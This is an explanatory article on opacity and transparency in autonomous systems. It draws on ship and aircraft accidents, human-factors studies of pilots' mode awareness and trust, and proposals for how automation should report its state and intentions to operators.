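# Opacity and transparency in autonomous systems: how machines can show operators what they are doing

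## Why some autonomous systems are hard to inspect

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that choose and carry out actions with some independence from the people responsible for them. Examples include autopilots, driverless cars, military drones and the software assistants that companies now build on language models. The person in charge of such a system often cannot tell what it is doing, why, or what it will do next. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have worried about this problem since computers entered airliner cockpits in the 1970s. They call it opacity, and they call most of their proposed remedies transparency.

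The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty is a clear case. On 10 June 1995, while sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, the ship ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers believed they were about 17 miles away from there. Nobody was killed or injured. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, put the cost at about $7 million in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

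Fifty-two minutes after the ship left port, the cable between its satellite-navigation (GPS) receiver and the antenna had come loose (NTSB, 1997). The receiver fell back on dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's position from its heading and speed since the last known position and doesn't account for drift. The autopilot steered by these estimates for more than thirty hours while wind and sea pushed the ship west-southwest.

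The bridge crew had very little indication that the GPS receiver had switched to dead reckoning. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the International Chamber of Shipping, the main console went from GPS positions to dead-reckoned ones without any perceptible change. The receiver showed the letters DR and SOL in very small characters on its own screen, but it stood in the chart room behind the console, and its alarm lasted one second. It had a connection for a loud external alarm, which the installer never wired up. The autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoned position and would have sounded an alarm if this was more than 200 metres from the receiver's position. Once the receiver was dead-reckoning as well, the autopilot was comparing two estimates of the same kind, so the check was almost certain to pass.

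The officers' instruments therefore agreed with one another. According to the NTSB, the chief officer saw a radar target at about the time, bearing and distance at which he expected a particular buoy, and took it for the buoy. Glare from the setting sun kept him from checking by eye. The master came up later that evening and saw displays showing the ship within 200 metres of its intended track. Besides the equipment, the NTSB cited the officers' overreliance on automation, the cruise line's training, and the second officer's failure to act on several cues that the ship was off course. Still, it concluded that a working external alarm would have alerted the officers shortly after they left Bermuda.

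In this literature, an agent is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with some independence from its operator. The operator is the person who directs, supervises or relies on the agent while it works. On the Royal Majesty, the agent was the autopilot and the operator was the officer on watch. Feedback is information about the agent's own activity that the agent, or a display attached to it, gives the operator before, during or after an action. A system is opaque when the operator cannot tell what the agent is doing, why, or what it will do next. Transparency is the degree to which the operator can see the agent's state, reasons and expected actions. A system can be opaque even when the operator has plenty of data. The officers had charts, radar and a continuous position readout, but they lacked one fact about where the readout came from.

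### Two opposite meanings of "transparent"

The word "transparent" is confusing because engineers use it in two nearly opposite ways. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022), van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir call these "seeing-through" and "seeing-into". In the seeing-through sense, a good machine is one the user doesn't notice. Someone steering a robot from a distance, for example, wants low delay and an immersive picture so that they can handle remote objects as if directly. Programmers also use the word this way when they call a change to a system transparent because its users notice nothing.

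In the seeing-into sense, a transparent machine should let the operator observe what it is doing, why, and what comes next. These are roughly the three levels of the SAT model, which researchers have used to design the displays in many experiments. The Royal Majesty's console met the seeing-through standard because nobody noticed when it changed its source of navigation data, but for the same reason it failed the seeing-into standard badly. From here on, "transparency" means seeing into.

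### Where the opacity comes from

Charles Billings, a NASA researcher who came to aviation from aerospace medicine, drew up the best-known early list of what goes wrong. In *Human-Centered Aviation Automation* (1996) he linked many incidents and a few serious accidents to four properties of cockpit automation: complexity, autonomy, coupling, and opacity, which he glossed as "inadequate feedback to operators". A year later he gave a talk at a National Science Foundation workshop, and *Pitfalls of Automation* (2011), an online summary that credits the talk, has a longer version of the list:

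- complexity: the operator gets a partial or metaphorical explanation, and the real workings stay out of sight
- coupling: one function depends on another in ways that nobody has made obvious
- autonomy: the machine starts things by itself, and the operator has to work out whether an action is appropriate or a fault
- opacity: the machine does not communicate what it is doing or why, or does so poorly or ambiguously
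- peripheralization: reliable machines distance people from the details, and over time people stop attending to them
- brittleness: behaviour is good inside the conditions the designers planned for and unpredictable outside them
- clumsiness: the machine asks for least when things are quiet and for most when the operator is already busy
- surprises: the machine behaves in an unexpected and apparently erroneous way

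The list mixes causes with effects, since operators are surprised when several of the other items combine. Its "opacity" covers only missing feedback, the fault that the psychologist Donald Norman also singled out. In the wider sense defined above, complexity, coupling and autonomy also make a machine opaque, even when every indicator light works. A better display helps a great deal with some sources of opacity and hardly at all with others.

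Displays help most when the machine already holds the information. The Royal Majesty's receiver had detected its own change of mode and marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's makers had not programmed it to read the mark. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006), which covers 37 accidents and other failures in aviation and elsewhere, describes a subtler example. Off the coast of Florida, the crew of an Airbus A300 believed that the autothrottle was holding their speed, but it had disengaged. The aircraft slowed to almost 40 knots below the speed they had last set, and stalled. The cockpit did display the change, with a green indicator that turned amber and a button light that went out. The investigators thought this too passive to attract anyone's attention, and pointed to other aircraft in which the warning flashes or sounds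 until a pilot cancels it. Showing the information somewhere on the panel is therefore not enough, but the remedy is inexpensive and well understood.

Systems with interacting modes are harder to inspect. A mode is a setting that determines how a machine responds to a given input. *Issues Concerning Human Centered* (2017), an online copy of Billings's talk, mentions modern airliners with ten modes for changing altitude, several of them conditional on other modes. Sheridan and Nadler's account of Korean Airlines flight 007 gives an example of a conditional mode. In 1983, two minutes after leaving Anchorage, the pilots engaged the autopilot in heading mode, which holds a compass direction. The inertial navigation system, which would have followed the planned route, takes over only when the aircraft is within 7.5 miles of that route and pointing sufficiently towards it. Apparently one of these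 conditions was never met, so the navigation system stayed "armed" without taking over. The autopilot kept to the old heading, and the aircraft drifted over Soviet territory, where a fighter shot it down.

That early 747 seems to have had no indicator for the heading mode. Adding one might have saved the flight, but it would not have taught anyone the 7.5-mile rule. In *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, Mauro distinguishes two main causes of such episodes and argues that they need different treatment. Either operators lack information about the state of the automation, or they have an inadequate mental model of how it works. A display can supply the missing information. It can also help somewhat with a poor mental model, for instance by showing which condition the machine is waiting for, but beyond some number of rules it makes more sense to reduce the rules or increase training.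 Adding automation can make this problem worse. Amelink (2010) observes that each addition brings new couplings, and the system may become more complex for operators even as it reduces their work.

Sometimes the maker knows what the machine does and keeps it from the people who use it. The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight-control function called MCAS, which, Mumaw explains, Boeing designed to reproduce the control feel and pitching behaviour of the previous 737. Two crews could not overcome its effects, and both aircraft crashed. In a January 2021 agreement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted misleading the regulator about MCAS. As a result, manuals and training materials for pilots at US airlines lacked information about it. No technical obstacle prevents disclosure in such a case, but the maker decides what a display shows, so regulators, customers or courts have to act before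 the interface designer can.

A system that relies on learned parameters can remain opaque to its operator even if its maker discloses everything. A neural network computes its output from a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the network performs well on examples. Nobody writes a rule for stop signs into the vision system of a driverless car, and the system may contain no single number that represents a stop sign. An engineer can print out all the parameters and still not know why the car braked. Some evidence also suggests that these networks pick up different features from the ones a person would name. Attackers have fooled them with stickers on road signs and with image noise too faint for people to see.

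A display can show the part of the computation that is already in human terms, such as the list of objects the car has detected and its confidence in each. Someone has to translate the rest into human terms before a display can show it. Researchers have developed methods for interpreting neural networks, but the resulting explanations may not be faithful, meaning that they may not match the process that produced the behaviour. An unfaithful explanation may well be worse than none, because the operator will act on it.

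### Are some of the obstacles permanent?

The philosopher of technology Mihály Héder argued in 2020 that several obstacles to inspecting autonomous machines are intrinsic to the situation in which people design them, and that engineers cannot remove these obstacles. He uses "opacity" to mean a barrier between the engineer and the machine, whereas human-factors researchers mean one between the operator and the machine. His argument also applies to operators, because engineers cannot build a display for something they do not know themselves.

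Héder starts from the fact that engineers build machines in layers. A driverless car has a body, computer hardware, an operating system and driving software, and each layer limits what the one above it can do without fully determining it. An engineer may prove that the software always keeps within certain bounds, but the proof holds only as long as the lower layers work, and the software cannot describe their condition. Héder's example is a real chemical computer, made of DNA, that plays perfect tic-tac-toe. If it ends up somewhere acidic and the reactions change, it will still produce some move, and nothing at the level of the game distinguishes a faulty move from a sound one. The problem is worse for a car, because the driving software can steer its own hardware into conditions that ruin it.

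His other examples are more mundane cases in which a car's behaviour depends on its body and surroundings as well as its program, so inspecting the program would not reveal it. A pale grey car has more accidents than an otherwise identical bright yellow one because pedestrians see it less well, although the plans for the software are the same for both. If a car's processor slows down when it gets hot, the car may classify the same street scene better on a cool day than on a warm one. A pedestrian in the car's path may jump to the same side towards which the car is about to swerve.

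These are mostly thought experiments, and they establish that designers cannot have certainty. It is less clear how much this should trouble operators, who arguably never needed complete knowledge. The principles in Billings's talk require only that the people in command be adequately informed and able to monitor the machine, predict its behavior, and intervene. A ship's officer, for example, needs to know when a GPS receiver has stopped calculating a position and what to do then, but not how it calculates one.

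Héder partly makes this reply when he suggests testing systems with users to find out which ones they feel they can predict. But users can feel this and be wrong. The officers of the Royal Majesty presumably felt that they could predict their ship rather well, so the bridge equipment would have passed such a test until the ship ran aground. Tests have to check users' predictions against what the machine then does.

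The reply is right that useful oversight does not require full knowledge, but Héder's layers still limit where the feedback can come from. The tic-tac-toe machine cannot detect that its own chemistry has spoiled, though an experimenter standing next to it can. The autopilot could not detect the loss of GPS, but the ship also carried a receiver for Loran-C, a navigation system that uses radio stations on land. The NTSB concluded in its letter to the shipping industry that the accident might not have happened if the autopilot had compared the two positions and sounded an alarm when they diverged. A display that relies only on the agent's account of itself can be no better than that account, while an independent instrument avoids this limit but has faults of its own.

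### What the studies measure

Researchers need experiments to find out whether a given kind of feedback helps. Most measure task performance along with some combination of situation awareness, mental workload, trust and reliance.

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and projecting what comes next. One standard way to measure it is SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. The experimenter freezes the simulation at unpredictable moments, blanks the screens, and asks the operator questions such as where the second vehicle is, how much fuel it has, and where it will be in two minutes. The experimenter then checks the answers against the simulator's record. SART, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, asks operators to rate the demands on their attention, the attention they had available, and how well they understood the situation. The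 usual formula adds available attention to understanding and subtracts demand. SART is much easier to run and doesn't interrupt the task, but operators can't rate their ignorance of things they don't know they are missing. The watch officers off Nantucket would probably have rated themselves highly, while a SAGAT question about the ship's position would have exposed a 17-mile error.

Mental workload is the share of a person's limited attention and effort that a task takes up. The usual questionnaire for measuring it is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well the person thinks they performed. Some laboratories add eye tracking, since pupils widen with mental effort (they also respond to light, so the screens have to match in brightness). In theory, transparency could raise or lower workload.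 Van de Merwe and colleagues point out that operators have to process the extra information, but an operator who can read the agent's state off a screen no longer has to work it out. The design of the display may decide which effect is larger.

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the agent will serve the operator's goals when the operator cannot be sure it will. Experimenters mostly measure it with questionnaires. Reliance is the operator's behaviour, and logs record directly whether the operator accepted the agent's proposal, left it running, or took over. Designers want calibrated reliance, in which the operator uses the agent when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong.

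Trust is a poor stand-in for calibrated reliance. Suppose an agent makes 100 proposals, of which 90 are right. An operator who trusts it completely and accepts everything makes 90 correct decisions. A more sceptical colleague knows that the agent errs one time in ten and so rejects ten proposals, but she cannot tell which ones are bad. On average she rejects nine good proposals and one bad one, and makes 82 correct decisions. She does worse even though her opinion of the agent is more accurate. To beat 90, she needs information that separates good proposals from bad ones case by case, which a general attitude towards the agent cannot provide, however well founded it is.

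Operators' reliance on a machine may not match their trust in it, because reliance has other causes too. A busy operator may accept proposals she doubts because she has no time to check them, and a company rule may require her to take over from a machine she fully trusts. Expertise does not guarantee appropriate reliance either. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, studied the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing. Its paper *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes that even among highly trained pilots, interfaces contribute to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine.

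Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an "automation conundrum" in which the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and step in effectively. Operators trust such a machine highly and are nearly always right to, but it still fails occasionally. A rise in average trust or in the acceptance rate during a transparency experiment is therefore ambiguous. The feedback may have helped operators recognise good proposals, or it may have made them readier to accept any proposal. To tell these apart, the experimenter has to include trials on which the agent is wrong and count the overrides on those trials separately.

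## Accidents and field studies of automation that does not report what it is doing

Much of the early case for transparency came from accidents. By the late 1980s critics were blaming such accidents on "overautomation", meaning that machines had taken over so much of the work that operators no longer knew the state of the aircraft or plant they were running. Donald Norman agreed that operators had lost track of the system's state, but in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), a paper for a Royal Society meeting, he attributed this to a lack of feedback. The machines handled small problems without reporting them, so operators learned of a problem only once it had grown too large for the machine to handle.

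### Norman's three incidents

In 1985, the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot kept correcting for the imbalance, which would otherwise have turned the nose to the right, until it could correct no further. The crew then had no time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they regained control, and was severely damaged.

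Norman's second incident comes from a voluntary report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Just after a three-engined airliner levelled off at 35,000 feet, the second officer was feeding all three engines from tank 2 when he noticed the level in tank 3 dropping. He told the captain, who sent him to look at the wing from a cabin window. Meanwhile, the captain saw that the control wheel was cocked to the right. When the first officer switched off the autopilot, the aircraft tended to roll. Fuel was streaming out of the wing, and the autopilot had been compensating for an imbalance that had already reached about 2,000 pounds.

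In both cases the crew could see the evidence. An autopilot of this kind moves the same controls as the pilots do, so the position of the wheel showed how much the autopilot was compensating. But a slowly turning wheel is easy to miss. While writing the paper, Norman took part in an informal replay of the fuel leak in a 727 simulator. The second officer again failed to notice the wheel turning, although he had read the report of the original incident.

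The third incident, the 1979 crash of a commuter aircraft landing on Cape Cod, involved no automation. The first officer had told the captain that they were too low, and the captain hadn't answered. This didn't alarm the first officer, because the captain rarely answered anyone and often flew low. The captain was also the president of the airline and had just hired the first officer. The captain was incapacitated, possibly dead of a heart attack. United Airlines had earlier run a simulator study in which captains feigned a subtle incapacitation during the approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit the ground, and the other crew member needed between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem.

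In the Cape Cod case, a silent person had much the same effect as a silent autopilot. Norman took this as evidence that automation itself is not the problem.

He added a thought experiment in which a captain hands control either to the autopilot or to a first officer who flies by hand. To the captain, both are automation. If an engine starts to lose power, the autopilot compensates and nobody notices. The first officer would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". That remark could prompt the captain to look for a problem even though it contains no diagnosis, as the second officer's comment about the odd fuel reading did.

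Norman's comparison of automation with human colleagues overstates how well people keep each other informed. The first officer on the Cape Cod flight testified that he made all but one of the required callouts, yet he did not question the captain's silence after any of them. Norman is comparing automation with a well-trained crew whose members talk freely, and he concedes that a better-socialised crew would have discovered the captain's condition.

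Norman gives two reasons why machines don't make such remarks. The first is that a designer's task is complete when the device performs its function, which it can do without telling anyone. The second is technical: any competent programmer could write a monitor for growing rudder corrections, or for fuel draining from the wrong tank, but the next fault will involve a different system. Norman thought a general solution required automation to monitor its own monitoring, and nobody knew how to build that. Ordinary single-threshold alarms were unreliable and already too numerous, and systems that reported more tended to irritate operators with repeated messages. He concluded that automation was stuck at an intermediate level, capable enough to take over the work but not to cope with abnormal events or communicate with operators about them, and that designers should make it either simpler or more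 intelligent. Klaus Christoffersen and David Woods later worked out design principles for the more intelligent kind.

These incidents show that silent compensation can turn a slow fault into a sudden emergency. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because Norman picked incidents that had gone badly or nearly so, and nobody counted the flights on which an autopilot silently corrected a harmless imbalance and saved the pilots some trouble. Norman also noted that accident rates had fallen as automation spread.

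### What airline pilots knew about their automation

Nadine Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University studied mode awareness in pilots who had not crashed. Mode awareness means knowing what the automation is doing in its current mode and being able to anticipate what it will do next. Their 1993 report for NASA, *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, covers the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300, a computer that can fly a programmed route and offers several automatic modes for climbing, descending and turning.

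They first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. About two thirds of the respondents agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they didn't understand. With a response rate of 15%, these percentages are unreliable, since pilots who had had trouble with the automation may have been more likely to reply. The pilots' accounts of what happened are more useful, and include 28 reports of mode changes they had not commanded. In most of these, the aircraft was climbing or descending at a rate the pilot had chosen. When the airspeed strayed too far, the system switched modes by itself and the rate changed dramatically.

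Air traffic control told one crew to level off at 29,000 feet, and they did, but the aircraft's computer still held the planned cruising altitude of 31,000. The aircraft later flew past the point where it should have started descending. By the time the crew discovered the mismatch, their speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. When they started the descent, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to regain its planned path, which triggered an alert at air traffic control.

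Sarter and Woods observed ten crews in training, who had much the same difficulties, and then ran an experiment. Twenty airline pilots flew a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in airline service and averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits, and six were finishing their training on it. An instructor sat in the other seat. During quiet stretches, the experimenters asked what the automation would do next or how the pilot would handle some event. They also built a few traps into the flight.

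| Task or question | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Describe how to abort the take-off at 40 knots | 16 left out disconnecting the autothrottle |
| Predict the two main autothrottle indications during the take-off run | 5 named both, 12 named one, 3 named neither |
| Say at what altitude the go-around mode becomes available | 5 knew |
| Say how to leave the approach mode once it has locked on to the landing beams | 3 knew all three ways, 7 knew none |
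| Set up an automatic approach | 8 forgot to lower the selected altitude first, and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend |

The first of these errors could be dangerous because, below 64 knots, the autothrottle is still driving the thrust levers towards take-off power. If the pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting the autothrottle, it pushes them forward again. Of the 16 pilots who left out disconnecting the autothrottle, three realised their mistake when the experimenters asked about it directly.

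At about 3,000 feet, the experimenters also cut the glideslope signal, the radio beam that marks the correct descent path. The glideslope indicator and the guidance bars vanished from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display. Nobody timed the delays precisely, but Sarter and Woods reasonably conclude that removing a symbol is a poor way to announce a fault.

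The experiment shows that experienced pilots can fly an aircraft routinely while lacking knowledge they would need in an emergency. Some were unaware of the gap, and one said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." The figures should not be read as failure rates in service, because Sarter and Woods chose the harder situations after earlier pilots had stumbled over them, and several of the results are spoken answers to hypothetical questions. Fewer than six pilots had trouble with any of the basic route-programming tasks.

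The experiment doesn't show how much of this a better display would fix, because every pilot used the same display. Sarter and Woods blame both weak feedback and faulty mental models, and they think each makes the other worse. A pilot who gets little feedback from the automation has few chances to find out that he misunderstands it.

### Asiana Airlines flight 214

Twenty years later a mistake of this kind contributed to a crash. On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 from Seoul carrying 307 people struck a seawall at San Francisco International Airport, and three passengers died. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) explains how the crew lost automatic control of their airspeed without knowing it.

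The pilot flying was a captain in training on the 777, and the instructor beside him was supervising a trainee for the first time. Five nautical miles from the runway, they were well above the proper descent path. To descend faster, the trainee selected flight level change, a mode that flies the aircraft to whatever altitude the pilots have set. He expected it to reduce thrust. But according to the Flight Safety Foundation, less than a minute earlier he had set the altitude to 3,000 feet, in case they had to abandon the landing, and had apparently forgotten. The aircraft was below 3,000 feet, so it began to climb.

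He quickly disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This stopped the climb but also put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed. HOLD was meant as a convenience. As the NTSB investigator Roger Cox explains, pilots of older aircraft had to disengage the autothrottle before temporarily adjusting the thrust. The 777's autothrottle detects the pilot's hand on the levers and lets the pilot control the thrust.

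The mode indications changed to HOLD, and none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed. The trainee had not called out his selection of flight level change, as the airline's procedures required, and the instructor was probably attending to the flaps. Each pilot had a flight director, which draws guidance bars on his display, and Asiana crews had an informal habit of switching both off on a visual approach and then turning the instructor's back on. On this approach, the two were never off at the same moment. If they had been, the autothrottle would have returned to controlling speed and held the correct 137 knots. The NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides on the investigation, adds that the 777's operating and training manuals didn't mention this reset.

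At 500 feet the aircraft was only slightly high and was slowing through 137 knots, so the approach looked better than it was. The thrust levers were still at idle, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of the correct 700. At that rate it would reach the ground in 25 seconds. At about 200 feet the crew noticed that they were low and slow. At 90 feet and 110 knots the instructor said "speed" and added thrust, but it was too late to climb away.

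The trainee told investigators that he had believed the autothrottle was "always working", even in HOLD (UPI, 2013). Two pilots from his training class remembered an instructor telling them specifically that it would not re-engage by itself. But FlightGlobal reported that other 777 and 787 pilots had misunderstood the same interaction, and the NTSB listed poor descriptions of the system in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training among the contributing causes.

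The display did report the mode, but in a form that helped only pilots who already understood what the mode did. To someone who thinks the autothrottle always maintains a safe airspeed, the word HOLD might even be reassuring. A message stating the consequence, that nothing was now controlling the speed, would have corrected the pilot's belief as well as informing him of the change. So far, the accident fits Norman's argument well.

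Other facts fit his argument less well. The instruments showed the airspeed, and a row of lights beside the runway turned from white to red as the aircraft sank. The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring to expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. Human colleagues were also present, as in the thought experiment, but the instructor did not call out the speed until the aircraft was down to 90 feet.

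Asiana evidently thought a different display would have saved the aircraft. According to Claims Journal (2014), the airline wanted the NTSB to recommend an audible warning, and US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem. The 777 had a low-speed alert, but its designers had intended it for cruising flight. The NTSB suggested that an alert for landings might need to account for altitude and engine response time.

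Investigators can say with confidence what the autothrottle would have done with both flight directors off, because it follows fixed rules. An early warning would probably have helped, but they have no comparable way to establish how a tired crew would have responded to it.

The crash also does not show how common the error is. The 777 had flown with an autothrottle for 18 years by then, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014). Crews may have missed the change to HOLD many times in those years and landed safely, and accident files would not include those flights.

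### An aircraft that announces its recovery

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the US Air Force's F-16 takes control far more abruptly than an autothrottle does. Earlier equipment on fighter aircraft warned of an approaching collision with the ground but relied on the pilot to respond. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb and colleagues, 2011) describes how such a system warns the pilot, takes control, flies the aircraft out of danger and then gives control back. Two chevrons on the head-up display move toward each other as the recovery approaches, and it begins when they meet, so the pilot can see that the system is about to act and roughly how soon.

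*Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes the system's fourth confirmed save. The warning and symbols made no difference in this case because the pilot was unconscious. Feedback matters to conscious pilots because without it they might fight the manoeuvre or come to distrust the system.

Researchers who studied pilots' trust in Auto GCAS found that much of it rested on the system's behaviour. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, traced test pilots' trust to several factors:

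- The algorithm avoids nuisance activations, in which the aircraft takes over when the pilot doesn't need it to.
- The recovery resembles the manoeuvre that a pilot would choose.
- Training let pilots assess the system's reliability and see it demonstrated.

In a related case study, Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) also looked at cultural and organisational influences on trust, including the history of the system's development.

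Auto GCAS is therefore weaker support for Norman than it first appears. It announces itself and pilots trust it, but it also has one purpose, acts rarely and briefly, and moves the aircraft much as a pilot would, so it is easy to understand even with a modest display. The 737's flight management system has many interacting modes and works throughout the flight, so adding a pair of chevrons to it would help far less. The studies also measured trust, which is different from relying on a machine at the right moments, as the arithmetic in the previous section showed.

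### Would operators attend to better feedback?

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised a more basic difficulty six years before Norman, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the result and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching. Experiments on vigilance had shown that when very little happens on a display, even a highly motivated person can't keep attending to it for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. A screen that compares actual values with target values doesn't solve it either, Bainbridge argued, because operators will stop looking at the screen if the computer almost never fails.

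The automation conundrum, described in the previous section, extends this worry to any highly reliable automation. In a 2000 presentation, Mica Endsley, the human-factors researcher associated with the term, listed three ways automation erodes situation awareness: changes in the feedback operators receive, complacency in monitoring, and a shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it. Better displays directly address the first, but if Endsley is right, a well-informed operator can still lose situation awareness through complacency or passivity.

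Norman has a partial answer, because he wanted feedback that works like a colleague's remark rather than another gauge, and a captain can hear a remark while looking out of the window. Bainbridge had already observed that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by working against it, as happened on the China Airlines 747. She proposed a similar remedy, in which the automation would watch for unusual movements in the variables it controls and would fail obviously.

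Reports from the machine can cause problems too. Infrequent reports leave the operator out of touch in between, but frequent ones make the machine like the nagging back-seat driver Norman described. Bainbridge also asked who would notice when the alarm system itself stopped working. Nobody aboard the Royal Majesty noticed that its external alarm was not connected.

A larger disagreement concerns what operators need besides information. Bainbridge reported that people who controlled industrial processes by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly takes over from a machine has no such preparation, and his manual skills may also have faded. In Norman's fuel leak, the second officer noticed the falling fuel level while he was feeding the engines and scanning the gauges as part of his job. No one noticed the control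 wheel, which nobody was using, until he had spoken. This fits Bainbridge's observation that manual operators notice odd behaviour in the variables they use for control but may easily miss it in others. The incident therefore supports giving operators something to do as much as it supports giving them feedback.

Asiana's policy was to use automation as fully as possible, and its crews usually left the autopilot on until they had descended to 1,000 feet. The NTSB judged that with more practice at flying the 777 by hand, the trainee would most likely have recognised that his speed was decaying and added power. Like the claims about an audible warning, this judgement is weakened by being about what might have happened. But if it is right, no display could have given him everything he lacked. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to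 intervene, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

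## Proposals for what an agent should tell its operator

Norman wanted automation to comment on its work as a colleague would, but he left open what the comments should contain. Several research groups have since tried to specify this. Nearly all their lists include what the agent is doing, why, and what will probably happen next. The groups differ on how much of this an operator needs during the work, and on what the agent should know about the operator.

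### Automation as a team member

In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argued that many automated systems work only because resourceful people put up with uncommunicative machines. They therefore thought investigators' tendency to look for human error when people and automation perform badly together was backwards. They asked designers to build in two properties from the start: observability, which lets users see what the automation is doing and will do next, and directability, which lets users redirect it fluently when they see a need to intervene.

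To make automation observable, they recommended feedback that marks events, because a display of current values leaves the operator to notice every change. The feedback should also indicate what is likely to happen next, so that the operator knows what to expect and where to look. It should form patterns that she can read at a glance, without calculating from separate numbers. On the China Airlines 747, such a display might have signalled that the autopilot had begun to compensate for an imbalance, estimated when it would reach the limit of what it could correct, and shown a bar moving towards that limit.

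Woods then wrote a longer list with the psychologist Gary Klein and others, *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (Klein et al., 2004). It starts from how people work together. People doing a job together enter into what Klein and his colleagues called a Basic Compact, a mostly unspoken agreement to pursue shared goals and to warn the others before dropping out. A driver rushing someone to hospital turns on his hazard lights to warn other drivers that he may no longer behave predictably. Team members must also be able to predict and direct each other, and they must maintain common ground, meaning the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share.

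Common ground takes work even when everyone has the same display. At an Army exercise that the group observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared screen. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had seen it, so he called to make sure.

Their ten challenges apply these requirements to machines. Some are about understanding people, negotiating goals and planning collaboratively. The one closest to transparency is for agents to make their targets, states, capacities, intentions, changes and upcoming actions obvious. Klein and his co-authors knew that this contradicts the common advice to build systems that users barely notice. But they had good reason to want machines to be more explicit than people, because we often guess what a teammate is thinking by imagining ourselves in his place, and this rarely works with a machine.

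Another challenge concerns attention. An agent should signal when it is having trouble and when it is nearing the limit of its authority, but an alarm with a fixed threshold will usually go off too early or too late. A good human colleague judges when to speak from what the other person is doing and already knows. Klein and colleagues described this problem but could not solve it. Their last challenge, keeping the agent's signals economical, conflicts with the rest because every signal takes time and energy to send and interpret.

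They thought no existing or foreseeable machine could fully enter into a Basic Compact. At best, an agent might one day be a team member in the way a young child or a novice can be. The list therefore works better as a research agenda than as a specification. It is much harder for a designer to check whether an agent "understands and accepts" the team's goals than to check whether a display shows the agent's current target.

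*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) gives designers a more usable method, which keeps three requirements: observability, predictability and directability. Predictability means that each party acts regularly enough for the other to rely on it when planning. All three requirements apply to the person as well as the robot. Designers break a job into small tasks, list the abilities that each task needs, and record whether the robot or the person can do it alone, can do it unreliably, or needs help. Wherever one depends on the other, they work out what each must be able to observe, predict and direct.

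If a robot can turn a valve but often fails to recognise one, the operator needs to see where the robot has located the valve and be able to correct that location. She probably doesn't need to know how the robot plans its grip. Because the method derives the feedback from the particular ways in which the robot and operator depend on each other, it helps a designer decide what to leave out, which a general list of things to disclose can't do.

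### What the robot shows about itself and about the human

Joseph Lyons, who later studied pilots' trust in Auto GCAS, proposed in 2013 that transparency should run in two directions. In robot-to-human transparency, the robot conveys information about itself and its view of the world. In robot-of-human transparency, it conveys what it has understood about the person. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, a review for Australia's defence science agency, sets out the six kinds of information that Lyons had in mind:

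- intentional (about the robot): what it is for and how it pursues that purpose, including whether it may override a human order
- task (about the robot): its current goal, its progress, its capabilities and its tendency to make errors
- analytical (about the robot): how it reaches its decisions
- environmental (about the robot): how it senses its surroundings and what it takes them to be like
- teamwork (about the human): who is responsible for which task, and how much autonomy the robot has at the moment
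- human state (about the human): what it has detected of the person's mental, emotional and physical condition

The analytical kind is useful when the operator has information that the robot lacks. Lyons's example is a robot that locates emergency zones by combining satellite images with readings from sensors on the ground. If the operator knows this and learns that someone has tampered with the ground sensors, she can discount the robot's output or take over.

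Accidents give good support to teamwork transparency, in which the agent shows its operator how tasks are divided between them. When the autothrottle on Asiana flight 214 went into HOLD, the pilots became responsible for the airspeed, but none of them knew it. A display of who was controlling what would have given them that information.

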